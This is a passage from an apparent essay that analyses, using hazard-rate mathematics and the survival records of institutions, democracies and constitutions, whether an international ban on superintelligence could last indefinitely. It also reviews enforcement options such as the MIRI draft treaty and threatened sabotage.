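It is more natural to expect the easy improvements to come first and the cuts to get smaller. Suppose a ban starts with a 1% yearly risk of failure, and that risk falls by 3% in the first year, but each later cut is 2% smaller than the last (3%, then 2.94%, then about 2.88%). The cuts then add up to a finite total. By the same theorem, applied to the share of the original risk that remains, the risk settles at about 0.22% a year instead of falling to zero, so the ban eventually fails. A fading reduction therefore leads to the third result in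 Avenhaus and colleagues' paper.

### Slower declines and risk floors

A ban can survive even if the yearly reductions in its risk of failure shrink over time, depending on how quickly they shrink. For example, yearly risks of 0.01/(1 + t/50) and 0.01/(1 + t/50)², where t is the ban's age in years, both start at 1% and fall forever. In the long run, the first falls in proportion to 1/t and the second in proportion to 1/t².

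In the first case, the cumulative risk after t years is 0.5 × ln(1 + t/50). This grows slowly but without limit, so the ban is sure to fail eventually. In the second case, the cumulative risk is 0.5 × t/(t + 50), which never exceeds 0.5, so the ban has a chance of e^(−0.5), or 61%, of lasting forever.

The table compares these two with the earlier cases and adds a ban with a risk floor. That ban's yearly risk starts just above 1%. Of that, 0.01 percentage points are permanent, and the rest shrinks by 3% a year.

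| How the yearly risk behaves | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls 1% a year | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls 3% a year | 73% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 0.01/(1 + t/50) | 58% | 22% | 7% | 0 |
| 0.01/(1 + t/50)² | 72% | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Falls 3% a year to a floor of 0.01% | 72% | 65% | 26% | 0 |

In both formulas that include t, the ban's age in years, the risk falls by a smaller percentage each year. In the squared version, it falls by about 4% in the first year, 1.3% a year after a century and 0.2% a year after a millennium. In the version without the square, the yearly falls are about half as large. As a rough rule, an old ban can last forever only if its risk keeps falling each year by a fraction clearly larger than 1/t, which is 0.5% for a 200-year-old ban.

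Some familiar kinds of improvement are too slow to make a ban last. Lindy's law is the observation that technologies and other things that don't physically wear out have a longer life ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if the expected remaining life is always proportional to present age, the chance of survival falls as a power of age. The hazard rate at age t is then proportional to 1/t. If the expected remaining life equals the present age, the yearly risk is 2/t, or 2% at 100 years and 1% at 200. The yearly risk to a ban that followed Lindy's law would therefore keep falling, but the ban would still be certain to fail eventually.

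The death rate in human childhood is an example of a risk that falls too slowly. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015) finds that in the United States in 1923, the death rate in early life fell with age roughly as 1/t^0.88. The exponent would have to be above 1 for the cumulative risk to stay finite. The decline also ends, and in adults the death rate doubles about every ten years. An early fall in risk, even a steep one, is therefore poor evidence about the risk in the distant future.

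Death rates seem to level off in extreme old age. In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) studied carefully verified records of people who lived past 105. They found that the yearly risk of death stops rising after about age 109 and stays roughly constant. Death therefore doesn't become certain at any particular age, and they typically estimated no upper limit on human lifespan. But nobody with a constant yearly risk of death lives forever. Similarly, a ban whose yearly risk of failure never falls below some fixed level above zero will eventually fail, even though it has no expiry date.

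### One constant cause is enough

Eubanks shows how risk can be lowered using computer hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any given year. The owner starts with one copy of some data, adds another drive in a separate place each year, and rebuilds any that fail. The data is lost only if every drive fails in the same year. The chance of that is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. If each drive had a 10% yearly chance of failure, the data would have an 89% chance. However, a single source of risk that doesn't shrink can keep the yearly risk above a floor.

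Layers of enforcement could have a similar effect in an AI ban. Chip registries, inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers can each catch a project that the others miss. If their failures were independent, adding a layer at regular intervals would reduce the risk exponentially, even if no single layer were very reliable.

But the layers might not fail independently. In Eubanks's example, a comet would destroy every hard drive at once, and a great-power war might end registries and inspections together. Adding another group of inspectors would do little to reduce the risk of such a war.

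In general, if several causes can end a ban, the chance that it lasts forever is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Medical statisticians use the same rule for patients who face more than one cause of death, according to the methods review *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026). If the ban's chance of surviving one of the causes is zero, its chance of lasting forever is also zero.

Suppose that a ban has a 1% risk of failure in its first year. Of that, 0.95 percentage points come from causes whose risk the ban's members reduce by 3% every year, and the other 0.05 points come from the risk of a great-power war, which never changes. War starts as a twentieth of the yearly risk and becomes half of it after about 97 years, because the other risks have shrunk. The ban has a 70% chance of lasting a century, a 44% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 6% chance of lasting five thousand.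 Without the risk of war, it would have a 73% chance of lasting forever.

In the early decades of a ban, it makes sense to work on the largest causes of failure, but later the causes that matter are those nobody has managed to reduce.

Hellman came to a similar view of nuclear war, listing small wars, computer errors, terrorists and weapons custodians who drink as possible causes. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman concluded that people would have to deal with every one of these small probabilities and with what he saw as their common source, the mentality of war. That conclusion is correct if the goal is to avoid nuclear war forever. Over a century, though, it would be reasonable to ignore a source that adds 0.001% a year, because it would add only 0.1% in total.

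The condition also requires the inspectorate to keep getting better, or the world around it to keep getting safer. Eubanks writes that "complacency is the kiss of death" for anything meant to last indefinitely. If states build a very good inspectorate but only maintain it at the same standard, and the dangers it faces also stay the same, the yearly risk stays constant and the ban eventually fails.

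### Failing eventually and failing soon

Disaster is all but inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't fall or its decline fades too fast, and people who argue that it is inevitable often omit this condition. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, writes that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given long enough, and cites Avenhaus and colleagues for this. Their paper supports the claim only under that condition. If the risk falls by a constant factor each year, it is always above zero, yet war may never come.

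Rendall adds that it makes no difference if people partly control the risk, because they partly control pandemics too, and pandemics keep happening. This is a fair objection to the idea that human control is enough by itself, but control does matter if people use it to keep lowering the risk. Nye compares human affairs to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. A scare like that helps a ban last forever only if its effect lasts. If governments relax again after ten years, the yearly risk returns to its old level and the cumulative risk keeps growing.

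Rendall's solution is different and probably more realistic. He doubts that deterrence can last indefinitely or that it has to, since some new development may make nuclear weapons harmless or irrelevant. The risk only has to be low enough for people to get through the next few centuries. Similarly, an AI ban would only have to last until people no longer need it.

Whether a ban has any chance of lasting forever can be a very poor guide to which ban is better over a limited period. In the table of falling risks, the ban with a floor of 0.01% is certain to fail eventually, while the one whose risk falls by 1% a year has a 37% chance of lasting forever. Yet the ban with the floor is more likely to still be in force throughout roughly the first 6,700 years. The floor reduces its chance of lasting a thousand years by only about a tenth, from 72% to 65%.

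In an extreme example, two bans both have a first-year risk of 1%. The first ban's risk falls as 1/t, so that it is 0.01/t in year t, and the second's falls very slightly faster, as 1/t^1.01. The first ban is certain to fail eventually, while the second has a 37% chance of lasting forever. After a thousand years, though, their chances of having survived are 92.8% and 93.0%. The first ban would take about 10³⁰ years to reach a 50% chance of having failed, far longer than the present age of the universe.

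Nobody could use a record to distinguish these two bans either. Whether a cumulative risk is finite depends entirely on what happens after any given date, however late, so the answer must rest on an assumption about how the trend continues. Belzile and colleagues warn about such assumptions. Before good data on the very old existed, researchers extrapolated death rates from around age 100 to 120 and beyond. The results fit later records badly because the rise in the death rate levelled off. Those researchers were studying death, which happens to everyone, whereas a worldwide AI ban would supply only one case.

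The phrase "sooner or later" also leaves out how long failure might take. Nye writes that if the chance of nuclear war is 1% in every 40 years, it reaches 99% after 8,000 years, by which time he says people may have more pressing concerns. The chance after 8,000 years would actually be 87%, and it would take about 18,000 years to reach 99%.

Showing that a ban will *probably* fail within some period therefore requires a different argument from showing that it will fail eventually. Failure becomes more likely than not once the cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly risks over that period, passes about 0.69. Over two centuries, that requires an average risk of about 0.35% a year. A ban with a constant 1% yearly risk reaches 0.69 in 69 years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by 3% a year, the sum never reaches 0.69. Even if the risk permanently stopped falling after the first century,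 reaching 0.69 would take about another 750 years.

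## Whether institutions become safer as they age

A permanent ban needs a yearly risk of failure that keeps falling, and its defenders often expect this to happen as the ban ages. They argue that a ban is weakest when new and becomes stronger as people learn to run it and get used to living under it.

There are good reasons to expect an AI ban to become somewhat safer with age. In the first year, inspectors would hardly know what normal chip orders or power bills look like, so a hidden cluster would be hard to find. After thirty years of records, it would be much easier. By then, most engineers would have trained for permitted work and never considered anything else. Governments also tend to keep the institutions they have, because setting up a new one takes years of negotiation. Some people would come to depend on the ban for their living, including inspectors and perhaps the makers of narrow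 AI tools, whom the ban would protect from competition with general AI.

Age could also weaken a ban. Survivors of Hiroshima could describe what nuclear weapons do, but a successful ban on superintelligence would leave nobody who had seen the danger, so each generation would have to take it on trust. Inspectors who have found nothing for forty years may stop looking hard, and legislators may question whether inspections are worth funding. A treaty that describes one decade's hardware can be hard to update if every amendment needs every member's consent. A ministry that wants to cheat will also know exactly what inspectors check after hosting them for thirty years.

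The best evidence on which of these effects are stronger comes from institutions that are already old.

### International organizations

An international organization would probably run an AI ban. Governments founded 561 such organizations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades. The average excludes organizations that still exist, so it understates how long a new one is likely to last. The risk of ending is highest in the first three decades and roughly levels off by about age 50.

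Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found a similar pattern in a sample of 150 organizations. Half of them lasted at least about 65 years. A constant risk of about 1.1% a year would produce the same result, but the actual risk was higher than that early on and became steadier at around age 40. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had become part of another organization, and 89 still existed.

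A ban can outlast the institution that runs it if a successor keeps the rules in force. The world's trade rules, for instance, outlived the 1947 agreement that set them. Almost half of the 218 endings were mergers or replacements, so the 39% figure overstates how often cooperation collapsed.

Debre and Dijkstra used a Cox model to estimate how much each trait of an organization multiplies its yearly risk of death. The size of the permanent staff mattered most. Organizations with more than 50 staff had about a quarter of the yearly risk of smaller but otherwise similar ones over the whole period since 1815, and about a tenth since 1945. Only four large organizations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization.

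This gives some support to the idea that people who benefit from an institution come to protect it. The political scientist Susan Strange argued that officials at international organizations would fight for their organizations because they had too much to lose, including generous pensions. But governments may also hire more staff for the organizations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra don't try to settle which explanation is right.

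A more serious problem is that the study measures whether an organization survives, not whether it still does its job. NATO outlived the Soviet threat that led to its creation. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep its headquarters and staff for a century even if member states stopped giving it access to their data centers. Its officials would have strong reasons to save the inspectorate, but weaker reasons to confront a powerful member over a suspicious cluster if they might lose their funding as a result.

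An inspectorate with a single task may also age worse than most organizations. In the same study, the risk that an organization with a narrow task would cease to exist rose each year relative to the risk for a general-purpose one. The evidence is weak, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of seven versions of the model. The effect is plausible, though, because an inspectorate for a single ban can't move on to new problems when the old one fades, as a general-purpose organization can.

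The evidence on rigidity is mixed. Organizations did not last longer when their treaties had clauses that made them easier to amend or leave. Those that used majority voting had a high risk of death at first, but after about ten years their risk fell below that of organizations that needed consensus. Perhaps stable voting coalitions take a decade to form.

Wars and political upheavals make it harder to isolate the effect of age. *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks have been a leading immediate reason why international organizations end since 1815, and that organizations are most vulnerable if they are new, have few members or lack a central structure. About 29% of existing organizations ended in the 1940s (a yearly risk of 3.4%), 5% in the 1980s (0.5%) and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War (2.0%). An organization founded in 1950 therefore turned 40 just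 as the yearly risk rose to four times its 1980s level.

Age gave no clear protection against the largest early shock either. Of the 47 organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors had about twice as many members as those that ended. Age made no difference to survival, but this is a limited test because most of the 47 were fairly young. The landmine treaty was 26 years old when five of Russia's neighbors gave notice that they were leaving.

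A large membership does not reliably protect an organization either. Organizations with more members were more likely to survive in the full set of 561, but Debre and Dijkstra found no such effect once they accounted for staff size and other traits. Large membership may be a result of success, since organizations that work well attract members and failing ones lose them.

### When the weak cases die first

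Even a clear fall in risk with age across a group of institutions doesn't show that any of them became safer, because the weak ones may have failed first.

Suppose 1,000 institutions start on the same day. Half are fragile, with a 5% yearly risk of failure, and half are sturdy, with a 0.5% risk. Each institution's risk stays the same every year.

| Age | Fragile ones left | Sturdy ones left | Average yearly risk of those left |
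|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2.75% |
| 10 | 299 | 476 | 2.2% |
| 25 | 139 | 441 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 38 | 389 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 303 | 0.5% |

The institutions in this example don't learn as they age, yet the overall risk of failure falls by four-fifths over a century. A researcher who knew only how many institutions failed at each age could easily attribute the decline to experience and settled norms.

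For small risks, a simple formula describes what happens:

yearly change in the group's risk ≈ average change in its members' risks − variance of their risks

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' risks from the group's mean. It matters because members with above-average risk drop out faster, which lowers the mean, and the mean falls faster when the members' risks are further apart. At the start of the example, every institution's risk is 2.25 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.0225², or about 0.0005. The group's risk therefore falls by about 0.05 percentage points in the first year, even though no member's own risk has changed.

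This sorting can even hide a rise in each institution's own risk. If every institution in the example became 1% more likely to fail each year than the year before, each survivor's yearly risk of failure would be 64% higher after 50 years than at the start. Yet the average risk among the survivors would have fallen from 2.75% to about 1.2%.

The effect weakens any argument from the record of international organizations that a ban would become safer with age. Organizations differ widely in funding, purpose and membership, so some of the fall in risk over the first few decades must come from the weaker ones failing early. The survival curves alone don't show how much.

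### What democracies add

The most careful attempts to separate sorting from real improvement have studied democracies. Political scientists have long said that a democracy "consolidates" when it becomes secure enough that a return to dictatorship is very unlikely. But a fragile democracy can also survive for decades through luck.

In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, an article from 2008, the political scientist Milan Svolik built a model with both kinds of survivor in it. Some share c of democracies is consolidated and never fails. The rest are fragile, with a probability F(t) of lasting t years. The share of all democracies that last t years is then

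S(t) = c + (1 − c) × F(t)

If c, the share of democracies that are consolidated from the start, is 30%, for example, and fragile democracies have a 3% yearly risk of failure, consolidated ones make up 44% of the survivors after 20 years and 73% after 60. With enough democracies, a researcher can estimate c because the survival curve flattens as the fragile ones disappear. In the model, a country's traits can also have one effect on its chance of being consolidated and another on when it fails if it is fragile.

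Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before affected whether a democracy was consolidated, but only recessions affected when fragile democracies failed. He also found that earlier studies had underestimated the risk of early failure and overestimated the risk of late failure, as one would expect if they treated consolidated and fragile democracies as one group.

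But the model assumes that consolidated democracies have no risk. With two centuries of data, that is hard to distinguish from a yearly risk of one in 10,000, which, if it stayed constant, would almost certainly end a ban meant to last forever.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014), a later article, examines more directly whether democracies change with age. It looks for a "change point", an age at which the risk drops sharply and stays down, and it treats military coups separately from takeovers by elected leaders who abolish or rig elections. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik 2014) reports 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were coups, 27 were takeovers by incumbents, six happened during civil wars, and two happened during popular uprisings.

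The risk of a coup fell substantially after about two decades and stayed low. Svolik estimates that this cut the yearly risk of breakdown from one in 33 to one in 200. The risk of a takeover by the incumbent showed no such drop.

This is better evidence of real maturing than a falling survival curve. Sorting usually lowers risk gradually, whereas the model is designed to detect a large drop at a particular age. If fragile countries were just dropping out, one might also expect the risk of takeovers to fall along with the risk of coups. The comparison isn't conclusive, because countries could be fragile in different ways. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, so the countries with the most dangerous armies may have dropped out early, leaving the rest just as prone to takeovers.

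Researchers can also mistake the effect of historical period for the effect of age. Coups were the main cause of breakdown during the Cold War and have since become much rarer, so many democracies grew older as the world became safer for them. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016, reports that breakdowns came in cycles instead of following a steady trend. Comparing old and new democracies in the same year partly separates the effect of age from that of period.

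A single worldwide ban could not be compared with others, and because it would age as the calendar advanced, the effect of its age would be hard to separate from the effect of changing times. If it lasted forty years, it might always have been sturdy, it might have improved, or it might have been lucky. Drills would provide better evidence. A government could hide a cluster with the agency's permission and time how long the inspectors took to find it. If they took six months in the ban's second year and two weeks in its twentieth, they would have improved, at least at finding the sort of cluster used in the drills.

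### Constitutions and premodern states

Constitutions, like a permanent ban, are usually meant to last indefinitely. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of all constitutions written since 1789 have ended by about age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. The average risk of ending is therefore about 3.8% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% a year from then until 50. Fragile constitutions failing early could easily explain a drop that small, so these figures are little evidence that individual constitutions become safer with age.

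They also found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, give more groups a stake in them and are more detailed. The finding on amendment points the other way from the one on treaty clauses, possibly because a government that dislikes a rigid constitution often has to replace it, while a state that dislikes a treaty can ignore it or leave. An AI ban would probably need regular amendment as hardware changes, but the power to amend also gives members a lawful way to weaken it.

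Premodern states offer less support for the idea that institutions become safer with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of them. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off. Possible reasons for the rise include environmental damage, growing inequality and the burden of running an increasingly complex society.

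Sorting lowers a group's risk as the group ages, which makes this result more impressive. If the observed risk rose anyway, the surviving states must on average have been weakening by more than the curve shows. A falling curve is much weaker evidence of improvement, since sorting could produce it even if no state became safer.

But there is also a bias in the other direction. A kingdom that fell apart after five years is less likely to have left records than one that lasted two hundred, so young states may look safer than they were. Premodern states also faced dangers, such as exhausted soil and disputed successions, that have no clear equivalent in an inspectorate. The study is a reason to doubt that old institutions are always safer, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly an AI ban would decay.

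### Splitting the risk by cause

Svolik's contrast between coups and takeovers suggests that a ban might become less vulnerable to some causes of failure as it ages, but not to others.

By analogy, open withdrawal from a ban could become less likely as the ban ages. After a few decades, leaving might bring sanctions, the loss of trade in permitted chips and the hostility of every other member. Proposing to leave might sound as reckless as proposing to leave the nuclear treaty does in most countries today. This would do little to deter a secret program, since a state that hides its violation faces these consequences only if others discover it.

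Loosened definitions more closely resemble a takeover by an incumbent. The people in charge of the ban would weaken it from within, perhaps by approving ever more capable systems as "narrow tools". Each exception might look reasonable, and nobody would have to break a rule. Svolik observes that coups succeed where elected governments are too weak, while takeovers happen where leaders have gathered too much power. This creates a conflict between remedies for a ban, because an agency strong enough to stop a defiant state might also be strong enough to grant exceptions to its most powerful members.

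As one cause of failure becomes rarer, the others account for a larger share of the failures that still occur. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, sorted the democratic breakdowns in several databases by cause. Incumbents were responsible for 49% of breakdowns in the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, and 76% in Freedom House's data, which start in 1972. The databases define democracy differently, but all show that coups have become rarer, and Treisman attributes incumbents' larger share to this decline rather than to an unusual wave of takeovers.

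The hazard rate for a ban should therefore be a sum, with a separate term for each cause:

h(t) = h_withdrawal(t) + h_secret(t) + h_loosening(t) + …

A researcher can estimate the term for one cause from a set of institutions by counting the failures from that cause and dividing by the total years in which institutions were exposed to it. An institution that fails for another reason adds no more years after that point, as with replaced organizations in Debre and Dijkstra's estimate of the risk of death. The total risk can be calculated without assuming that the causes are independent, but predicting what would happen if one of them disappeared requires that assumption, which is often false. Treisman notes that a coup may follow years of democratic erosion, or soldiers may step in against a president who is already dismantling democracy, as in Panama in 1951. Similarly, a state might leave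 an AI ban because it suspects a rival of running a secret program.

Suppose a ban starts with a yearly failure risk of 1%, made up of 0.7 percentage points from open withdrawal, 0.2 from secret programs and 0.1 from loosened definitions. After 20 years, the risk of withdrawal falls to a sixth of its starting level, about the same proportional drop as in Svolik's figures. The other risks don't change.

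| What happens after 20 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 37% | 0.7% |
| Only the risk of withdrawal drops to a sixth | 59% | 11% |
| The whole risk drops to a sixth | 72% | 37% |

Someone who saw withdrawals become rare and assumed that the ban as a whole had matured would overestimate its chance of lasting 500 years by a factor of more than three. Secret programs and loosened definitions account for 30% of the risk at the start, but 72% after withdrawals become rare. They are also the hardest causes to observe. Everyone notices when a state withdraws, but a secret program may go undetected for years, and people may disagree about whether a definition has become looser. The available statistics would therefore tend to cover the part of the risk that had fallen.

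### Whether the decline is fast enough

Even a single drop in yearly risk makes a large difference over a century or two. A democracy with a 3% yearly risk has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If its risk falls to 0.5% after 20 years, as in Svolik's estimate, the chance rises to 36%, and most of the danger comes in the first two decades. A ban whose risk fell in the same way would need its strongest protection early.

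A ban has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of failure keeps falling, so a single drop is not enough. For international organizations and democracies, the risk seems to fall and then settle at a lower level. For constitutions it barely falls, and for premodern states it rose before leveling off.

The most optimistic evidence comes from estimates for the United States. Treisman found that democracies with high incomes and a long history of democracy are more likely to survive. Writing in Good Authority, a political science publication, he used these and other factors to estimate that the yearly risk of a democratic breakdown in the United States was nearly one in 25 at its 19th-century peak and less than one in 3,000 by 2016. If the peak was around the Civil War, the risk fell by about 3% a year on average, despite a rise during the Great Depression. If it kept falling at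 that rate forever, American democracy would have about a 99% chance of never breaking down.

That is hard to believe, and it doesn't follow from the estimate. There are far too few countries as rich and as long democratic as the United States to measure a risk of one in 3,000 by counting failures among them. The figure comes from a model fitted mostly to poorer and younger democracies. For Weimar Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler became chancellor, the model gives a risk 78 times higher, which is still under 3%. A model like this can rank countries sensibly by risk but be of little help in identifying one that is about to fail.

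Some scholars think political science was too relaxed about old democracies. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that deeper historical analysis would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the West, especially in the United States. Even the optimistic view allows for erosion short of breakdown. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, the Stanford Europe Center's summary of a talk by Treisman, describes some erosion in the quality of American democracy as still quite plausible. Such erosion might be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail.

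Part of the fall in the American risk also comes from economic growth, and a ban would have no obvious equivalent. Rising income seems to make a country's democracy safer, but a richer world might have more money to spend on breaking a ban.

Even 50 more years of data might not show whether institutions become safer as they age. If 100 mature institutions each have a yearly failure risk of 0.5% and that risk stays constant, about 22 of them will fail within 50 years. If the risk falls each year by 1% of its current level, about 18 will. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of four, so it would be hard to tell which had happened. Yet with a constant risk every institution will eventually fail, while with the falling risk each has about a 61% chance of lasting forever.

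## Deterring, stopping and reversing breaches

Institutions seem to get safer for a few decades at most, so the members of a ban can't count on its age to protect it. They can prepare for breaches, though. A state or company that breaks the ban brings it down only if nobody stops the project and nobody can undo the result. The yearly risk of failure is therefore a product:

yearly risk = a × u × r

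Here a is the chance that somebody attempts a serious breach in a given year, u is the chance that nobody stops the attempt, and r is the chance that nobody can undo what it produces.

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone tries to break the ban, that enforcers stop 95% of attempts, and that nobody can undo the rest. The yearly risk of failure is then 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, and the ban has a 78% chance of lasting a century.

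| Case | Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of an attempt, 95% stopped, none reversed | 0.25% | 78% | 8% |
| Half as many attempts | 0.125% | 88% | 29% |
| Original rate of attempts, but states reverse 80% of unstopped breaches | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |
| Half as many attempts, and 80% reversed | 0.025% | 98% | 78% |

Reversal does more good than deterrence here only because it cuts the risk by 80%, while deterrence cuts it by 50%. Halving any of the three chances has the same effect. If enforcers stopped 97.5% of attempts instead of 95%, half as many projects would get through, which would help as much as halving the number of attempts.

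### Did the nuclear treaty reduce attempts?

Deterrence lowers the chance of an attempted breach. The best evidence on whether a treaty can do this comes from nuclear weapons. Roughly thirty states have looked into getting them, and ten have built them. Nine have them now, because South Africa secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

Fewer states have started nuclear weapons programs since the late 1970s than in the decades before, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason. A government that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by promising not to build one. Argentina and Brazil, for example, joined in the 1990s, after they had wound down their nuclear rivalry. Comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect, because some members had chosen restraint before they joined.

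Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating each state's general attitude to treaties from the other agreements it had joined. After they accounted for that attitude, members were still less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that the treaty helped, but the correction is incomplete. A government's general attitude to treaties differs from its interest in a bomb, and it may lose that interest shortly before it signs.

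Sanctions have a selection problem of their own, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, along with the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against such programs a credible threat. Miller found that sanctions mostly failed to stop programs already under way, but that the threat of them deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. Because the states that feared sanctions most never became targets, the record of sanctions understates their effect. Many of those states also had less need for a bomb because the American military protected them, so the threat of sanctions may not fully explain their restraint.

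Miller's result implies that deterrence can reduce the number of attempts much more than it reduces the yearly risk of failure. Suppose the 5% yearly chance of an attempt consists of 4% from clumsy violators, whom enforcers stop 99% of the time, and 1% from well-hidden state programs, which they stop only 79% of the time. Overall, enforcers still stop 95% of attempts, so the yearly risk remains 0.25%. If the threat of sanctions then deters every clumsy violator, the number of attempts falls by four-fifths, but the yearly risk falls only to 0.21%. The ban's chance of lasting a century rises from 78% to 81%. This problem would be severe for an AI ban, because the United States and China are both the countries most likely to build superintelligence and the hardest to punish.

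There is less evidence on inspections, because nearly all members without nuclear weapons have to accept them, which leaves few uninspected members for comparison. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a large secret program, some of it in buildings close to the ones they were visiting. They discovered it only as a result of the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material.

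### The MIRI draft's enforcement ladder

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out escalating responses to breaches. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can call an inspection at a day's notice. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions (sabotage or military strikes).

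A member can also take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone inside or outside the treaty is trying to build superintelligence. It must try milder measures first, except in emergencies. It has to announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The Council reviews the attack afterward. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

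These measures look most convincing against countries that can't retaliate. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also run its own intelligence effort, so it might well detect a breach by the other anyway. But if diplomacy and sanctions then failed, the remaining option would be to attack a nuclear power's data centers, and a treaty clause against retaliation might by then do little to prevent it.

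Scher and colleagues mention gentler options left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or the main clusters could sit in third countries that would seize them if their owner left the treaty. A government might find it easier to use such a switch than to order an airstrike, which should make the threat more believable. The switches would have to work even after their host had spent years studying them.

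Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the main published case against moratorium treaties in *Superintelligence Strategy*, eight months before the MIRI draft. They argued that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that states would cheat on a treaty without verification and a threat of force. The MIRI draft provides for both, but how well the verification would work is much less certain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research and development. Physical inspections could begin at once, but a violator might spread a large training run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Nobody has measured what share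 of such attempts inspectors would catch, so the 95% in the table is an assumption.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that could start without any treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would begin by spying on the project and covertly sabotaging it. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. One red line Hendrycks has suggested is a fleet of thousands of AIs that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Since every state would expect this response, none would start such a project.

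Sabotage might delay a project without preventing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and that even Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's projects but never halted them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A Chinese government might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

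An attack can also provoke further attempts. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack prompted Saddam to start a secret weapons program. If so, the attack blocked one possible route to a bomb but made another attempt more likely and harder to detect.

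*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. Large data centers give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and a state that tried to protect them would have less money left for research. If it also refused all inspections, its rivals would know what it was doing. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is delay, which is mostly what Hendrycks and Khoja want. They hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence "for some years" until states can agree on something more stable. A permanent ban, though, would need the threat to work for every generation of governments and every new kind of hardware.

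Threats of sabotage also depend on each side seeing what the other is doing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an uncomfortable balance in which AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. The United States might also miss a real advance, as American officials apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

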